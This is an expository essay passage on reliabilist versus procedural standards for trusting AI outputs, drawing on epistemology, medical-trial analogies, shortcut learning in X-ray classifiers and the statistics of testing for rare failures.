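# Reliabilist and Procedural Standards for Trusting AI Outputs

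## What it means to ask whether an AI output can be trusted

Reliabilist and procedural standards are two answers to the question of what entitles a person to believe or act on the output of an artificial intelligence system. Under a reliabilist standard, the system only has to be usually right on similar cases. Under a procedural standard, the output must also come from approved steps of reasoning, development or review. The dispute draws on epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. It now matters in practice because organisations use large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large bodies of text and generate answers from them, in serious work such as medical triage and hiring. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) points out that many such settings have no ground truth, meaning no independently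 known right answer against which to check a recommendation.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose that a hospital pharmacy is choosing between two systems that answer queries about drug interactions. The pharmacy runs a trial of 1,000 queries to which it already knows the answers. System A gets 970 right. It returns a verdict and leaves no record of how it got there. System B gets only 920 right, but each of its answers cites sources from an approved list and follows a checklist. A reviewer reads B's record for every answer, catches and corrects 50 of the 80 errors, and spoils none of the correct answers. Both arrangements end with 970 right answers and 30 wrong ones. (The example is invented.)

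The hospital can't choose between the two arrangements by their final score, but they differ in other ways it might care about. Unlike A's result, B's depends on a person who keeps reading carefully. If she grew tired and caught 20 errors instead of 50, the total would drop to 940. On the other hand, a doctor who doubts one of A's answers can examine only the answer, and after an accident nobody could trace where the mistake arose. The better choice also depends on the use. A might work very well for screening a backlog of old prescriptions so that a pharmacist knows which to look at first, while B would be more helpful to a hospital that has to explain to a patient why it withheld a drug.

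### Relying and trusting, believing and acting

Philosophers usually distinguish between trusting a friend and trusting a car to start. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, treats trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Reliance is the expectation that something will go on performing as expected. Someone whose car fails to start is disappointed, but someone whose friend gives away a secret feels betrayed and may ask for an apology. Some philosophers say the extra factor is the trusted person's goodwill, and others say it is a commitment that the person ought to honour.

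Goodwill and commitment are hard to attribute to software. Ryan, one of the sceptics in the survey, concludes that people should speak of "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI". Ferrario and colleagues keep a minimal sense of trust, in which a physician trusts a system once she relies on it and no longer monitors it. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this adds anything to reliance, since people rely on many things they do not monitor. Nickel argues that a physician who gives a system some of her own authority to decide does have moral expectations, and that the system's makers have the duty to meet them.

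We can set most of this aside when choosing between A and B. Whether A could betray the hospital is a separate question from whether the hospital has good grounds to expect A's answers to be right. Reliabilists and proceduralists disagree about those grounds, so "trust" in their dispute mostly means justified reliance.

Whether to believe an answer and whether to act on it are also separate questions. A pharmacist who thinks there is a 97 percent chance that two drugs are safe together may reasonably believe that they are, but still call the prescriber because the call takes two minutes and a mistake could kill someone. A doctor may also delay a drug for an hour because of a warning she does not believe, if waiting does no harm. How much accuracy is enough therefore depends on what someone intends to do with the answer.

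Durán and Pozzi describe a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95 percent. A judge who used it to imprison someone for the shape of his nose would violate that person's rights, however accurate it was. The case is convincing about sentencing, but it leaves open whether the network's outputs were good grounds for belief. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes epistemic justification for using a model, which concerns the reliability of its outputs, from moral justification, which concerns such things as fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people the decisions affect. Some demands for procedure are demands for moral justification, and greater accuracy does not satisfy them.

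### Justification and access to it

A belief is justified if it is reasonable or permissible to hold, whether or not it is true. A pharmacist who consults A and receives one of its 30 wrong answers may still be justified in believing it. If she had picked the right answer by tossing a coin, her belief would be true but unjustified.

Philosophers disagree about whether a believer must have access to what justifies her belief. Internalists hold that she must be able to find, on reflection, what supports it, and externalists deny this. The best-known externalist theory is process reliabilism, Goldman's view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. A pharmacist who uses A may never have seen the results of the trial. An externalist can still count her beliefs as justified, provided that A is reliable, but an internalist will ask what reason she could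 give for them.

Hila (2025) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models come close to reliabilist justification but lack the internalist kind, because they pass on information for which other people already worked out the reasons. Hila worries mainly that people who accept correct results without understanding them hold their own beliefs on weaker grounds, and that when whole professions do this, the habit of asking for reasons decays. The argument assumes that only internalist justification produces knowledge, a premise an externalist would reject.

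The distinction between internalism and externalism is different from the one between procedures and track records. Once the hospital shows the pharmacist A's score, she has a reason she can state, and an internalist might accept it even though nobody has a record of A's reasoning. A system's makers may also have followed every approved step without its users knowing, which would satisfy a procedural standard but give the users no access to the grounds for trusting the system. Hila stresses understanding but also leaves room for track records, holding that when people lack the reasons for a claim, reflective knowledge requires them to evaluate the reliability of its source.

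### Opacity

A's users do not know how its answers come about. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity, a notion that comes from work on computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

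Opacity in this sense always depends on who is examining the output. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) gives the example of an output that can be transparent to an engineer who reads the model's raw probabilities in a terminal but entirely opaque to a compliance officer who must certify whether the model fabricates medical claims.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition leaves unclear which elements are relevant. If they are large, such as the solution of a set of equations for one moment, a scientist can know them, and the simulation turns out not to be opaque. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Durán and Formanek had proposed that a process is opaque when a person cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification, which Beisbart restates as being unable to check its correctness by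 hand. He finds this clearer but still too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

Opacity in this example is better treated as a matter of degree. B is less opaque than A in one respect, because a reader can see which sources are supposed to back an answer. But if both systems run on language models, no one can follow the computation inside B any more than the computation inside A. B's checklist is attached to the answer, but the hospital would have to find out whether it also records what produced the answer.

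*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* sets out the case that opacity does not harm justification. If the test set is large enough, and the cases met in practice have the same distribution as the test cases, then the error rate on the test reliably estimates the true error rate. This argument is inductive and does not depend on how the model works internally, so opacity is epistemically irrelevant to it.

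Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues are less optimistic in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. They distinguish trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system, and hold that users' trust should match the system's trustworthiness. When laypeople cannot follow a human expert's reasoning, they can still judge how far to trust the expert from track records, signs of bias and the views of other experts. These methods work badly for language models because users who do not know the training data cannot tell which subjects it covers well, and so where a good record is likely to continue. Heersmink and colleagues wrote about the chatbots of 2023, but the difficulty does not depend on those versions. It is compatible with the inductive argument, which depends on future queries resembling the test. Opacity makes it harder for an outsider to judge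 when this condition fails.

### Process and procedure

Part of the disagreement between the two camps is only verbal, because "process" and "procedure" sound like the same thing. Reliabilists use "process" to mean whatever causes the output, while proceduralists use "procedure" to mean a rule that someone has approved. Authors do not always keep to this usage. For example, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a computational process as an "input-output procedure" that transforms information by some method, and a procedure in that sense does not need anyone's approval.

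A process can run without a procedure, and a procedure can exist on paper without playing any part in the process, as it would if B generated its answers first and filled in the checklist afterwards. When people actually follow a procedure, however, it becomes one of the causes of the result and so part of the process. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) notes in defence of reliabilism that a careful reliabilist need not assess the model alone, and can define the process as answering with the support of retrieved documents, under a specified set of records, tools and checks. By that definition, B's process includes its reviewer and succeeds 97 percent of the time rather than 92 percent.

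Reliabilists therefore accept procedures and value them for their effect on accuracy. Suppose the hospital dropped B's checklist and the final score stayed at 970. A reliabilist would say the answers were as worthy of belief as before, while a proceduralist would say they had lost something they needed to be worthy of belief.

Approved procedures can apply to how the system reaches an answer, how developers build and test it, and how people review and use its output.

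*ReFIne* (2025) is an example of a demand on the steps. It concerns reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and it counts such a model as trustworthy only if people can easily follow the written steps, the steps accurately reflect how the model arrived at its answer, and the model assesses whether each step is rigorous. (*ReFIne* calls this self-assessment "reliability", which is not what a reliabilist means by the word.)

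System A fails any such demand, but it may still meet standards for how a system is built and tested. A hospital could require a trial of 1,000 queries with known answers before buying a system, and that trial is itself a procedure. So A has "no procedure" only in the sense that it leaves no record of its reasoning.

Procedures at the review and use stage, where B's reviewer works, also need not involve reading any reasoning. Vardi and Sedoc propose a "reliance certificate" for a single recommendation between two options, based wholly on how the model responds when someone repeats or varies the question. The tests repeat the same prompt, then change it in ways that leave the decision the same (by listing the options in another order, say), then make the case more specific, and finally extend it to broader or related cases. A recommendation that flips in either of the first two tests gets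 no warrant. One that flips only when the case becomes more specific gets conditional warrant, one that flips only in the extended cases gets basic warrant, and one that never flips gets strong warrant. On 100 prompts, stronger certificates went with greater agreement among independent human judges for all seven models, and significantly so for six. However, judges can agree on a wrong answer, and a model can give that answer consistently. The certificate measures how widely a recommendation holds up, which is useful where no answer key exists, but it does not give a success rate.

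### The two standards in their pure forms

Under the pure reliabilist standard, a person may trust an AI output if the system is accurate often enough on cases of that kind. Under the pure procedural standard, a person may trust an AI output only if the system, or the people responsible for it, followed approved steps in producing, testing or reviewing it. The reliabilist therefore treats accuracy as sufficient for trust, while the proceduralist treats following approved steps as necessary and can require accuracy as well.

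The two standards conflict over outputs from a system that is accurate enough but lacks the approved steps. Suppose the hospital requires 95 percent accuracy and a record of reasons for every answer. System A meets the first requirement but not the second, so a pure reliabilist accepts its answers, while a pure proceduralist refuses them and would still do so if its score rose to 999 in 1,000. System B with its reviewer satisfies both standards. Without her, B still has its checklist but falls below 95 percent, and a hospital that chose it over A for the sake of the record would accept 50 more wrong answers in every 1,000.

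Most authors hold a position between the two. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, starts from the reliabilist view that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding anything, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. It also requires, among other things, competence that experts have tested in each domain, an audit trail that lets others prove a claim wrong, and honesty about the limits of what the system knows. One reason it gives is that the accuracy of outputs may stop being a workable measure. If systems come to outperform human knowledge in critical areas, evaluators will have to turn to qualities of the process, such as whether the reasoning is testable and consistent. Computational reliabilism, the view of Durán and Formanek, combines the standards differently, by counting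 methods, track record and expertise as evidence that a process is reliable. On that view, B's checklist supports its answers only to the extent that it indicates they are likely to be right.

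## The case for trusting what is reliably accurate

The reliabilist standard for AI grew out of a theory about human beliefs. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, noted that wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, while sight, memory, good reasoning and introspection usually produce justified ones. His process reliabilism holds that whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process that produced it mostly leads to the truth or often leads to error.

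Even a belief that could not have been false can be unjustified if it has the wrong cause. In one of Goldman's examples, a man called Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth as a result of utterly confused reasoning. His belief is unjustified because reasoning like his usually goes wrong.

### Applying the theory to an AI output

Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only processes inside the believer's own mind. An answer on a screen is not yet a belief, but a pharmacist who reads System A's verdict on two drugs and accepts it forms one. As Vandenburgh (2023) points out in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, the probability that such a belief is true equals the model's accuracy over the relevant situations. System A got 970 of 1,000 queries right, so if her queries are like those in the trial, accepting its verdicts gives her true beliefs about 97 percent of the time. As an externalist,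 Goldman doesn't require her to know that her belief is justified. He thinks people can still be justified in believing the many facts they remember after forgetting where they learned them.

Some processes start from other beliefs, and it would be unfair to judge them unreliable because of errors in those beliefs. Goldman requires only that such a process be *conditionally* reliable, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. The inputs must also be justified. A language model that summarises patients' notes might do so very well and still give a doctor a false belief because a nurse typed in the wrong dose. If the doctor had no good grounds for trusting the notes, she has none for trusting the summary either.

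Goldman admitted in a note that a long chain of fairly reliable processes may be very unreliable as a whole. If a system takes ten steps, gets each right 97 percent of the time, and fails if any step fails, it will succeed only about 74 percent of the time (0.97^10, assuming independent errors). Goldman replied that ordinary thinking about justification overlooks this problem and that a stricter theory could deal with it. For a multi-step AI system, the obvious remedy is to measure the accuracy of the final output.

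Reliability can mean a frequency, which is the share of the beliefs a process actually produces that are true in the long run, or a propensity, which also covers what the process would produce in situations that could have arisen but did not. Goldman left the choice open because people usually assume that the two are about equal.

An AI system's frequency of success can differ from its propensity to succeed. Suppose the pharmacy has used A only for adults, and A makes many mistakes about children. If no child's prescription ever arrives, A's frequency of success stays at 97 percent. Its propensity to succeed is lower, because a child's prescription could easily arrive tomorrow. Goldman limited the relevant possibilities to realistic ones, close to actual circumstances, so A's failure on queries in a language that nobody at the hospital speaks would not count against it. The propensity reading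 seems more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a system, because she wants to know about the next case as well as the past ones.

Either reading needs a threshold. Sight is sometimes wrong, so it could not justify beliefs if only perfect processes counted, but even guessing could justify them if any success rate were enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold well above 50 percent but below 100. Goldman thought nobody should expect a more exact figure, because the ordinary idea of justification is vague. He also thought justification comes in degrees. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it from far away.

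A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs a specific threshold for accuracy. It might require 95 percent for a first screening and 99.9 percent for a system that releases drugs without a human check. Goldman's theory does not supply these numbers, since they depend on how the system is used.

### Trusting what nobody can explain

*Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) gives one reason to tie justification to reliability, and it carries over well to AI. People want both true beliefs and justified ones, and it would be strange if these wishes were unrelated. If justified beliefs are those that come from processes that mostly lead to the truth, it is easy to see why anyone would want them. Reliabilists' main rivals, evidentialists, hold that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. They can also claim a link with truth, since good evidence makes a belief probable.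 But Beddor notes that many of them count as evidence only what is accessible to the believer's own mind. A person could meet that standard and still form beliefs in a way that leads to falsehood far more often than to truth.

Another argument starts from abilities people already trust. Few of us could explain how our eyes and brains turn light into the sight of a tree, but we are justified in believing that the tree is there. Goldman made a similar point about small children and animals. They have no opinions about where their beliefs come from, so a theory that required such opinions would imply that they have no justified beliefs.

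The philosopher Richard Feldman's example of two bird-watchers extends this to trained skill. An expert and a novice get the same good look at a bird. The expert recognises the species at once and her belief is justified, while the novice's would not be, even if he came up with the same name. A reliabilist can say that the expert's way of identifying birds is usually right and the novice's is not. It doesn't matter whether she can list the features she went by.

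Feldman, however, is an evidentialist, and evidentialists explain the difference by what the expert knows about birds. *Forming Impressions* distinguishes two ways an expert's experience could be better than a novice's. Training might change how the bird looks to her, as better eyesight would, or it might leave her experience unchanged and give her background information to add to it. If she relies on background information, she has reasons after all, and she is a poor model for a system that gives none.

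The pharmacist is also more like a novice who takes the expert's word than like the expert herself. But the example still helps the reliabilist, because a novice who knows that the expert is nearly always right about birds is justified in believing her, even if neither of them can explain how she does it.

### The comparison with medicine

London argued in 2019 that doctors should treat opaque AI systems as they already treat drugs. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, base his argument on three features that drugs and machine learning share. Researchers link a drug to a benefit by association, they do not need a theory to establish the link, and for many drugs nobody knows the mechanism. Doctors still prescribe such drugs once randomised trials have shown that they work. These trials assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so that a difference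 in results is unlikely to come from a difference between the patients. If ignorance of the mechanism does not make it wrong to rely on a drug, it is hard to see why such ignorance should make it wrong to rely on a diagnostic program.

Researchers have run such trials on AI. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a study by Lang and colleagues (2023) of 80,033 women who attended breast screening. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to have her scans examined either by two human readers or by one human reader working with an AI system. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection in the two groups and much less work for the staff in the AI group. The researchers did not need to explain how the system recognised a tumour. However, they tested a radiologist working with the system, so the result does not show how the system would do alone.

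Ratti and Zuchowski accept much of London's comparison but deny that drug testing carries over to AI unchanged. Long practice has shown that trials work for drugs *despite* the three features, but it doesn't follow that trials will work equally well for other things with the same features. Ratti and Zuchowski also draw on Kimmelman and London's work on what drug research produces. A molecule becomes a treatment only when researchers find out at what dose, on what schedule, for which patients and for what result it does more good than harm. A physician then judges whether her patient fits those conditions. The matching information for an AI system would include its purpose, its intended users and equipment, its training data, and how its makers measured its performance.

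These conditions are harder to pin down for an AI system, because it may depend on things that nobody thought to record. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a program that learned to recognise Covid-19 from symptoms such as cough and loss of smell. When the virus mutated, the usual symptoms changed. People who knew which symptoms the program used could have predicted that it would get worse, but people who knew only its score could not. When a doctor makes the final decision, Grote, Genin and Sullivan say in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, the trial also has to show that doctors decide more reliably with the system than without it. They cite earlier work by Genin and Grote, who found that such trials raise methodological problems that drug trials do not, and that these problems may undermine the data.

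Unlike the molecule in a tablet, an AI model can also change after its trial. The company may retrain it the next month, and the trial would then be evidence about a product that the hospital no longer uses.

The difficulties that Ratti and Zuchowski describe limit what one trial can show, so a hospital has reason to test a system on its own patients and to test it again after every important change. They do not justify demanding an explanation of each answer, the requirement London set out to oppose. His argument would fail only if no practical test could establish how accurate an AI system is, and the difficulties are not that severe.

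### The clairvoyant and the man with a thermometer in his head

The best-known objection to reliabilism is that a person's beliefs can be reliably right and still be unjustified. Laurence BonJour argued this in 1980 with an example that Beddor retells. A man called Norman has clairvoyant hunches that are always correct, but he has never checked them and has no evidence for or against having such a power. One morning he has a hunch that the president is in New York, and he believes it.

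BonJour argued that Norman is irrational whether or not he believes he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no reason for that belief. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he should treat his belief about the president's location as an unfounded hunch. Yet on the simplest version of reliabilism, that belief is justified, because a reliable process produced it.

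In Keith Lehrer's similar case, a surgeon secretly implants a device in the brain of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature very accurately and gives him thoughts about it. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside and believes it without checking a thermometer. Lehrer held that Truetemp's belief is not justified, although the device is reliable.

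In an AI version, a nurse finds an unlabelled program on an old hospital computer, types in a question about two drugs, and believes the answer. The program is right 99 percent of the time, but she doesn't know that. Most people would say she should not have believed the answer.

Reliabilists can reply that Norman ignores reasons for doubt. Such a reason is a defeater, information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. Goldman had already made room for defeaters in 1979. In his example, the parents of a man called Jones tell him that his memories from the age of seven are false. They are lying, and his memories are reliable, but he has excellent reason to trust his parents and should stop believing the memories. Goldman therefore added the condition that a belief from a reliable process is justified only if no other reliable process available to the believer, such as thinking through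 the evidence she already has, would have led her to give the belief up.

In 1986 Goldman applied this idea to Norman. If Norman had such a power, he would surely have noticed by now that he kept forming beliefs for no apparent reason and that they turned out to be true. He has noticed nothing like this, so he should conclude that he has no such power. Beddor tests this reply by imagining Norman as a baby who believes through clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no chance to collect evidence either way. Beddor thinks the baby's belief is justified, or at least better justified than the adult's, which suggests that the evidence the adult ignores weakens his justification. The nurse is in the adult's position, because she knows that most unlabelled programs on old computers shouldn't be relied on for medical advice.

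This reply requires reliabilists to give an account of defeaters, and Goldman's condition gives the wrong result in some cases. Beddor describes a visitor to an exhibition who sees a red sculpture. A member of staff tells her that it is white but lit by red lights. The curator then tells her that his colleague is thinking of a different exhibit. She should now be justified again in believing that the sculpture is red. But believing the member of staff is still a reliable process available to her, and it would still lead her to give up her belief, so she remains unjustified under Goldman's condition.

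The same pattern is common with AI. A pharmacist who has read that language models invent facts has a reason to doubt System A. The trial should remove that doubt, at least for the kinds of query it covered. The natural explanation is that she now has better evidence. Beddor thinks the most promising theory would combine reliabilism with elements of evidentialism.

Evidence of a track record also answers BonJour more directly. Suppose Norman had written down his last 200 hunches, checked them against the newspapers, and found that every one was right. It would no longer be irrational for him to believe the next one, though he would understand clairvoyance no better than before. Goldman made the same point in a note about wishful thinking. If people in an imaginary world learned from experience that their wishes came true, and relied on that experience, their beliefs would be justified in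 an ordinary way.

This also deals with a difficulty in Goldman's own theory. He considered someone who believes whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, this process would never produce an error, but Goldman thought that the resulting beliefs would still not be justified. He suggested that the relevant processes must be able to work on any subject matter, which rules out a process that only takes assertions by the Pope. "Believe whatever System A says" would fail this requirement too. But people reason from samples about everything, so the pharmacist who infers from 1,000 tested queries that A will probably be right about the next one is using a process of the approved kind. (How broadly or narrowly to describe a process is a problem for reliabilists in general, known as the generality problem.)

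The examples of Norman and Truetemp therefore weaken the simplest form of reliabilism, because they make it hard to maintain that accuracy is enough even when nobody has any reason to expect it. But Norman lacks evidence that his hunches are accurate, and he could get it without learning anything about how they arise. A hospital that has tested A properly already has this kind of evidence.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

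Vandenburgh grants that a reliable model may justify its users' beliefs. But he takes trusting a model to mean accepting its outputs without further inquiry, and he argues that this is appropriate only if users are in a position to *know* that the outputs are correct, which a good test score alone does not ensure.

Philosophers have long held that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. A standard example is a clock that has stopped at 8:14. Someone who happens to glance at it at 8:14 has a true belief about the time, and a justified one, since clocks are usually right. But she doesn't know the time, because she would have believed the same thing a minute later.

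Vandenburgh's main example comes from work that DeGrave and colleagues published in 2021. A hospital trains a model to recognise Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of patients without Covid come from a collection at the US National Institutes of Health, and those of patients with Covid from another collection on GitHub. The model does extremely well in tests, but it has learned to use differences between the two collections that have nothing to do with the disease, such as how much space there is above the patient's shoulders.

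An ordinary test can miss such a fault. As Grote and colleagues explain, developers usually test a model on data held out from its training, and the score is a fair guide only to how the model will perform on similar data. If the test images come from the same two collections as the training images, the space above the shoulders helps the model just as much in the test. The high score is then correct for more images from those collections but is a poor guide to how the model will perform on the hospital's own patients.

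Researchers exposed the problem by testing the model on images from elsewhere, where it performed worse. They also used software that highlights the parts of an image that most affect the model's output, and it highlighted areas outside the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues then made artificial images that combined healthy lungs with background features from the images of Covid patients, and the model did worse on these too.

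A reliabilist can agree with Vandenburgh so far, because the model was less accurate in new settings. He therefore imagines a version that still relies partly on the space above the shoulders but is highly accurate in practice. He compares it to a well-known legal puzzle in which a bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 percent of the buses in the city. Blaming the company would be right more often than not, but most people think a court should look for a witness rather than hold it liable on this evidence alone. The figure is the company's share of the city's buses and contains no information specific to this crash. Vandenburgh thinks a model that relies on irrelevant features gives its users the same sort of evidence.

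He uses the idea of a safe belief to explain what is missing. A safe belief is one that could not easily have been false, given how the believer formed it. (The term has nothing to do with AI safety.) A belief is unsafe if it is false in some situations that differ only slightly from the actual one and in which the person forms it in the same way. The belief based on the stopped clock is unsafe because the time could easily have been 8:15, and the belief about the bus is unsafe because another company's bus could easily have crashed instead. If the imagined X-ray model would have given the same verdict on a healthy patient who stood in the same position, its correct verdict on a patient with Covid is also unsafe.

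A computer cannot tell how similar two situations are just by comparing the images. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but barely changes the situation. Conversely, an intruder in the hospital's records could replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, and the images would match in every pixel even though the situations were very different.

A model's answers can also be safe when it uses irrelevant information. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to say whether a number *x* is 0 or 1, and that also receives an irrelevant number *y*, again 0 or 1. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and answers "1" if *z* is greater than 0.5. If *x* is 0, *z* is 0, and if *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3, depending on *y*. The irrelevant number affects the calculation but can never change the answer, so every answer is safe. Someone who saw only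 that the model was using *y* might reject it for no good reason.

A belief does not become unsafe just because a clever attacker could have caused an error. Researchers have changed an image classifier's output by altering a single pixel, but people can also mistake a painted mule for a zebra. Vandenburgh holds that such tricks matter only where someone is likely to try them, and that a hospital may deal with them by restricting access to its data.

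### A model that is right 98 percent of the time and finds nobody

Vandenburgh also points out that a high score may come almost entirely from how common a disease is. If 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 980 times but finds none of the sick. The table compares it with an invented screening model that finds 18 of the 20 but raises a false alarm for 49 healthy people.

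| Among 1,000 patients, 20 of them ill | Always "healthy" | Screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients found | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 980 of 980 | 931 of 980 |
| Correct answers overall | 98% | 94.9% |
| Correct among "healthy" verdicts | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 931 of 933 (99.8%) |
| Correct among "ill" verdicts | none given | 18 of 67 (27%) |

Nobody would choose the program over the screening model, even though the program has higher overall accuracy. A reliabilist can reply that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Doctors use the test to find sick people, so the sick patients are the cases that count, and the program is wrong about all of them.

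This is a good reason not to buy the program, but it doesn't quite settle whether a doctor may believe its verdicts. In Goldman's theory, whether a belief is justified depends on how often the process that produced it produces true beliefs, and this program does so 98 percent of the time. A reliabilist could therefore accept that a doctor who believes the verdict "healthy" is justified. She would have been equally justified in believing the patient healthy before she switched the program on, because she already knew that only 2 percent of patients have the disease, and the verdict doesn't help her tell one patient from another.

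A reliabilist standard for AI should therefore require the system to improve on what its users could have concluded without it, which Goldman's theory of belief does not require. The screening model does this with both of its verdicts. A "healthy" verdict raises the chance that the patient is healthy from 98 to 99.8 percent, and an "ill" verdict raises the chance of illness from 2 to 27 percent. At 27 percent, the doctor should not believe that the patient is ill but has an excellent reason to order a second test.

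### How far the reliabilist reply succeeds

Vandenburgh reports the general reply that reliabilists make to objections like his, which is that a model's use of strange features is a problem only if it makes the model less accurate in practice. This reply works well for the actual X-ray classifier. The hospital was wrong to rely on the classifier's test score because the score did not reflect how the model would do on other patients. The propensity reading of reliability explains this mistake without any further idea of knowledge.

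It also works for some of the cases that Vandenburgh explains by safety. He imagines a model that separates Covid patients from healthy people very well but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. This hardly matters where SARS is rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, he says, even the correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS. But if 30 of every 100 patients whom the model diagnoses with Covid at that hospital have SARS, the model is right about only 70 of them, and a reliabilist who measures its accuracy there would reject it too.

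An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which covers only situations linked to the one at hand. Grote and colleagues report a proposal by Buijsman (2023) that local reliability is enough for justification, as long as the range of situations is wide enough to show that the right answer was not an accident. Vandenburgh similarly suggests that an alternative situation is near enough to matter if its probability, given the model's output, is above some threshold.

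The two sides disagree only about shortcuts that keep working. Vandenburgh mentions models that tell gulls from warblers partly by whether there is water in the picture. Since gulls are usually near water and warblers usually are not, such a model might be very accurate in the wild. He still considers its correct answers unsafe, because it would call a warbler a gull if the warbler were in front of the same water. But if warblers hardly ever appear there, that situation is very improbable, and by his own probability test it may be too remote to matter. He admits it is hard to decide whether to treat animals and their surroundings as independent. So it is not clear that an accurate model with a stable shortcut fails his standard.

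Even if it does fail, the reliabilist may ask why trust should require knowledge. Vandenburgh relies on the view that people should believe and act only on what they know. Medicine doesn't seem to work that way, since doctors prescribe drugs that help most patients without knowing whether they will help a particular patient, and waiting until they knew would do harm. The Blue Bus case is persuasive partly because it is about liability. A company can complain that it is morally unjustified to punish it for its size. Smart and colleagues, who want accountability as well as accuracy, would press such complaints on behalf of patients too, but a birdwatcher with a slightly odd app has no similar complaint.

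The reply is weaker as practical advice. A fault may matter only if it lowers accuracy in use, but a hospital has to decide whether to use a model before it has much evidence of that accuracy. Suppose the hospital tests 50 patients a week for a disease that 2 percent of them have. It will see about one sick patient a week, so seeing 20 will take about 20 weeks. If the model misses half of those, ten people will have gone home with the wrong diagnosis by then, and the hospital may not find out until they come back. Highlighting on the wrong part of an X-ray might have warned the doctors on the first day. Vandenburgh accepts that such highlighting can mislead, and the model with the irrelevant number *y* shows how. But a reliabilist still has good reason to treat it as a warning and to test the model on patients from another hospital before using it on her own patients.

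## The case for requiring approved procedures

Few authors hold the procedural standard in its pure form. The three best arguments for requiring approved steps support different conclusions. The statistical argument is that when a failure would do serious damage, nobody can run enough tests to show that failures are rare enough. The moral argument is that an institution owes the people it makes decisions about more than good results on average. The third argument applies to questions that have no correct answer until someone has followed a fair procedure.

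### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose the hospital wants a system to release drugs without a human check, and will accept fewer than 1 wrong release in 1,000. It tries a system on 1,000 queries, and the system gets them all right. This trial is too small to establish that the system meets the standard, because a system that fails once in 1,000 queries on average would still have a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes in the trial (0.999^1000).

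To work out how many queries would be enough, let *p* be the chance that the system fails on any one query. Assume that *p* is the same for every query and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of a right answer is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By a common convention, a tester rules out any failure rate that would have made the clean run less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate she cannot rule out is the one for which

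(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. When *n* is large, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 1,000, three times what the hospital will accept.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 299 |
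| Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

If a pharmacist takes two minutes to check each answer, 2,995 trials will take her about 100 hours, which is feasible for a hospital. The trials in the last row would take her about 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If she finds one mistake, the hospital will need about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 to claim a failure rate under 1 in 1,000.

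As with any trial, these figures hold only for queries like those in the test, and the count starts again whenever someone changes the system. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one, and that another long run without failures seems to be the only way to become confident that it has not.

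Littlewood and Strigini prefer a different calculation, which uses the test results to update what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer who started with no relevant beliefs, the chance that a program will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of ten, so the choice between them makes little difference to the problem.

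### What engineers did when testing ran out

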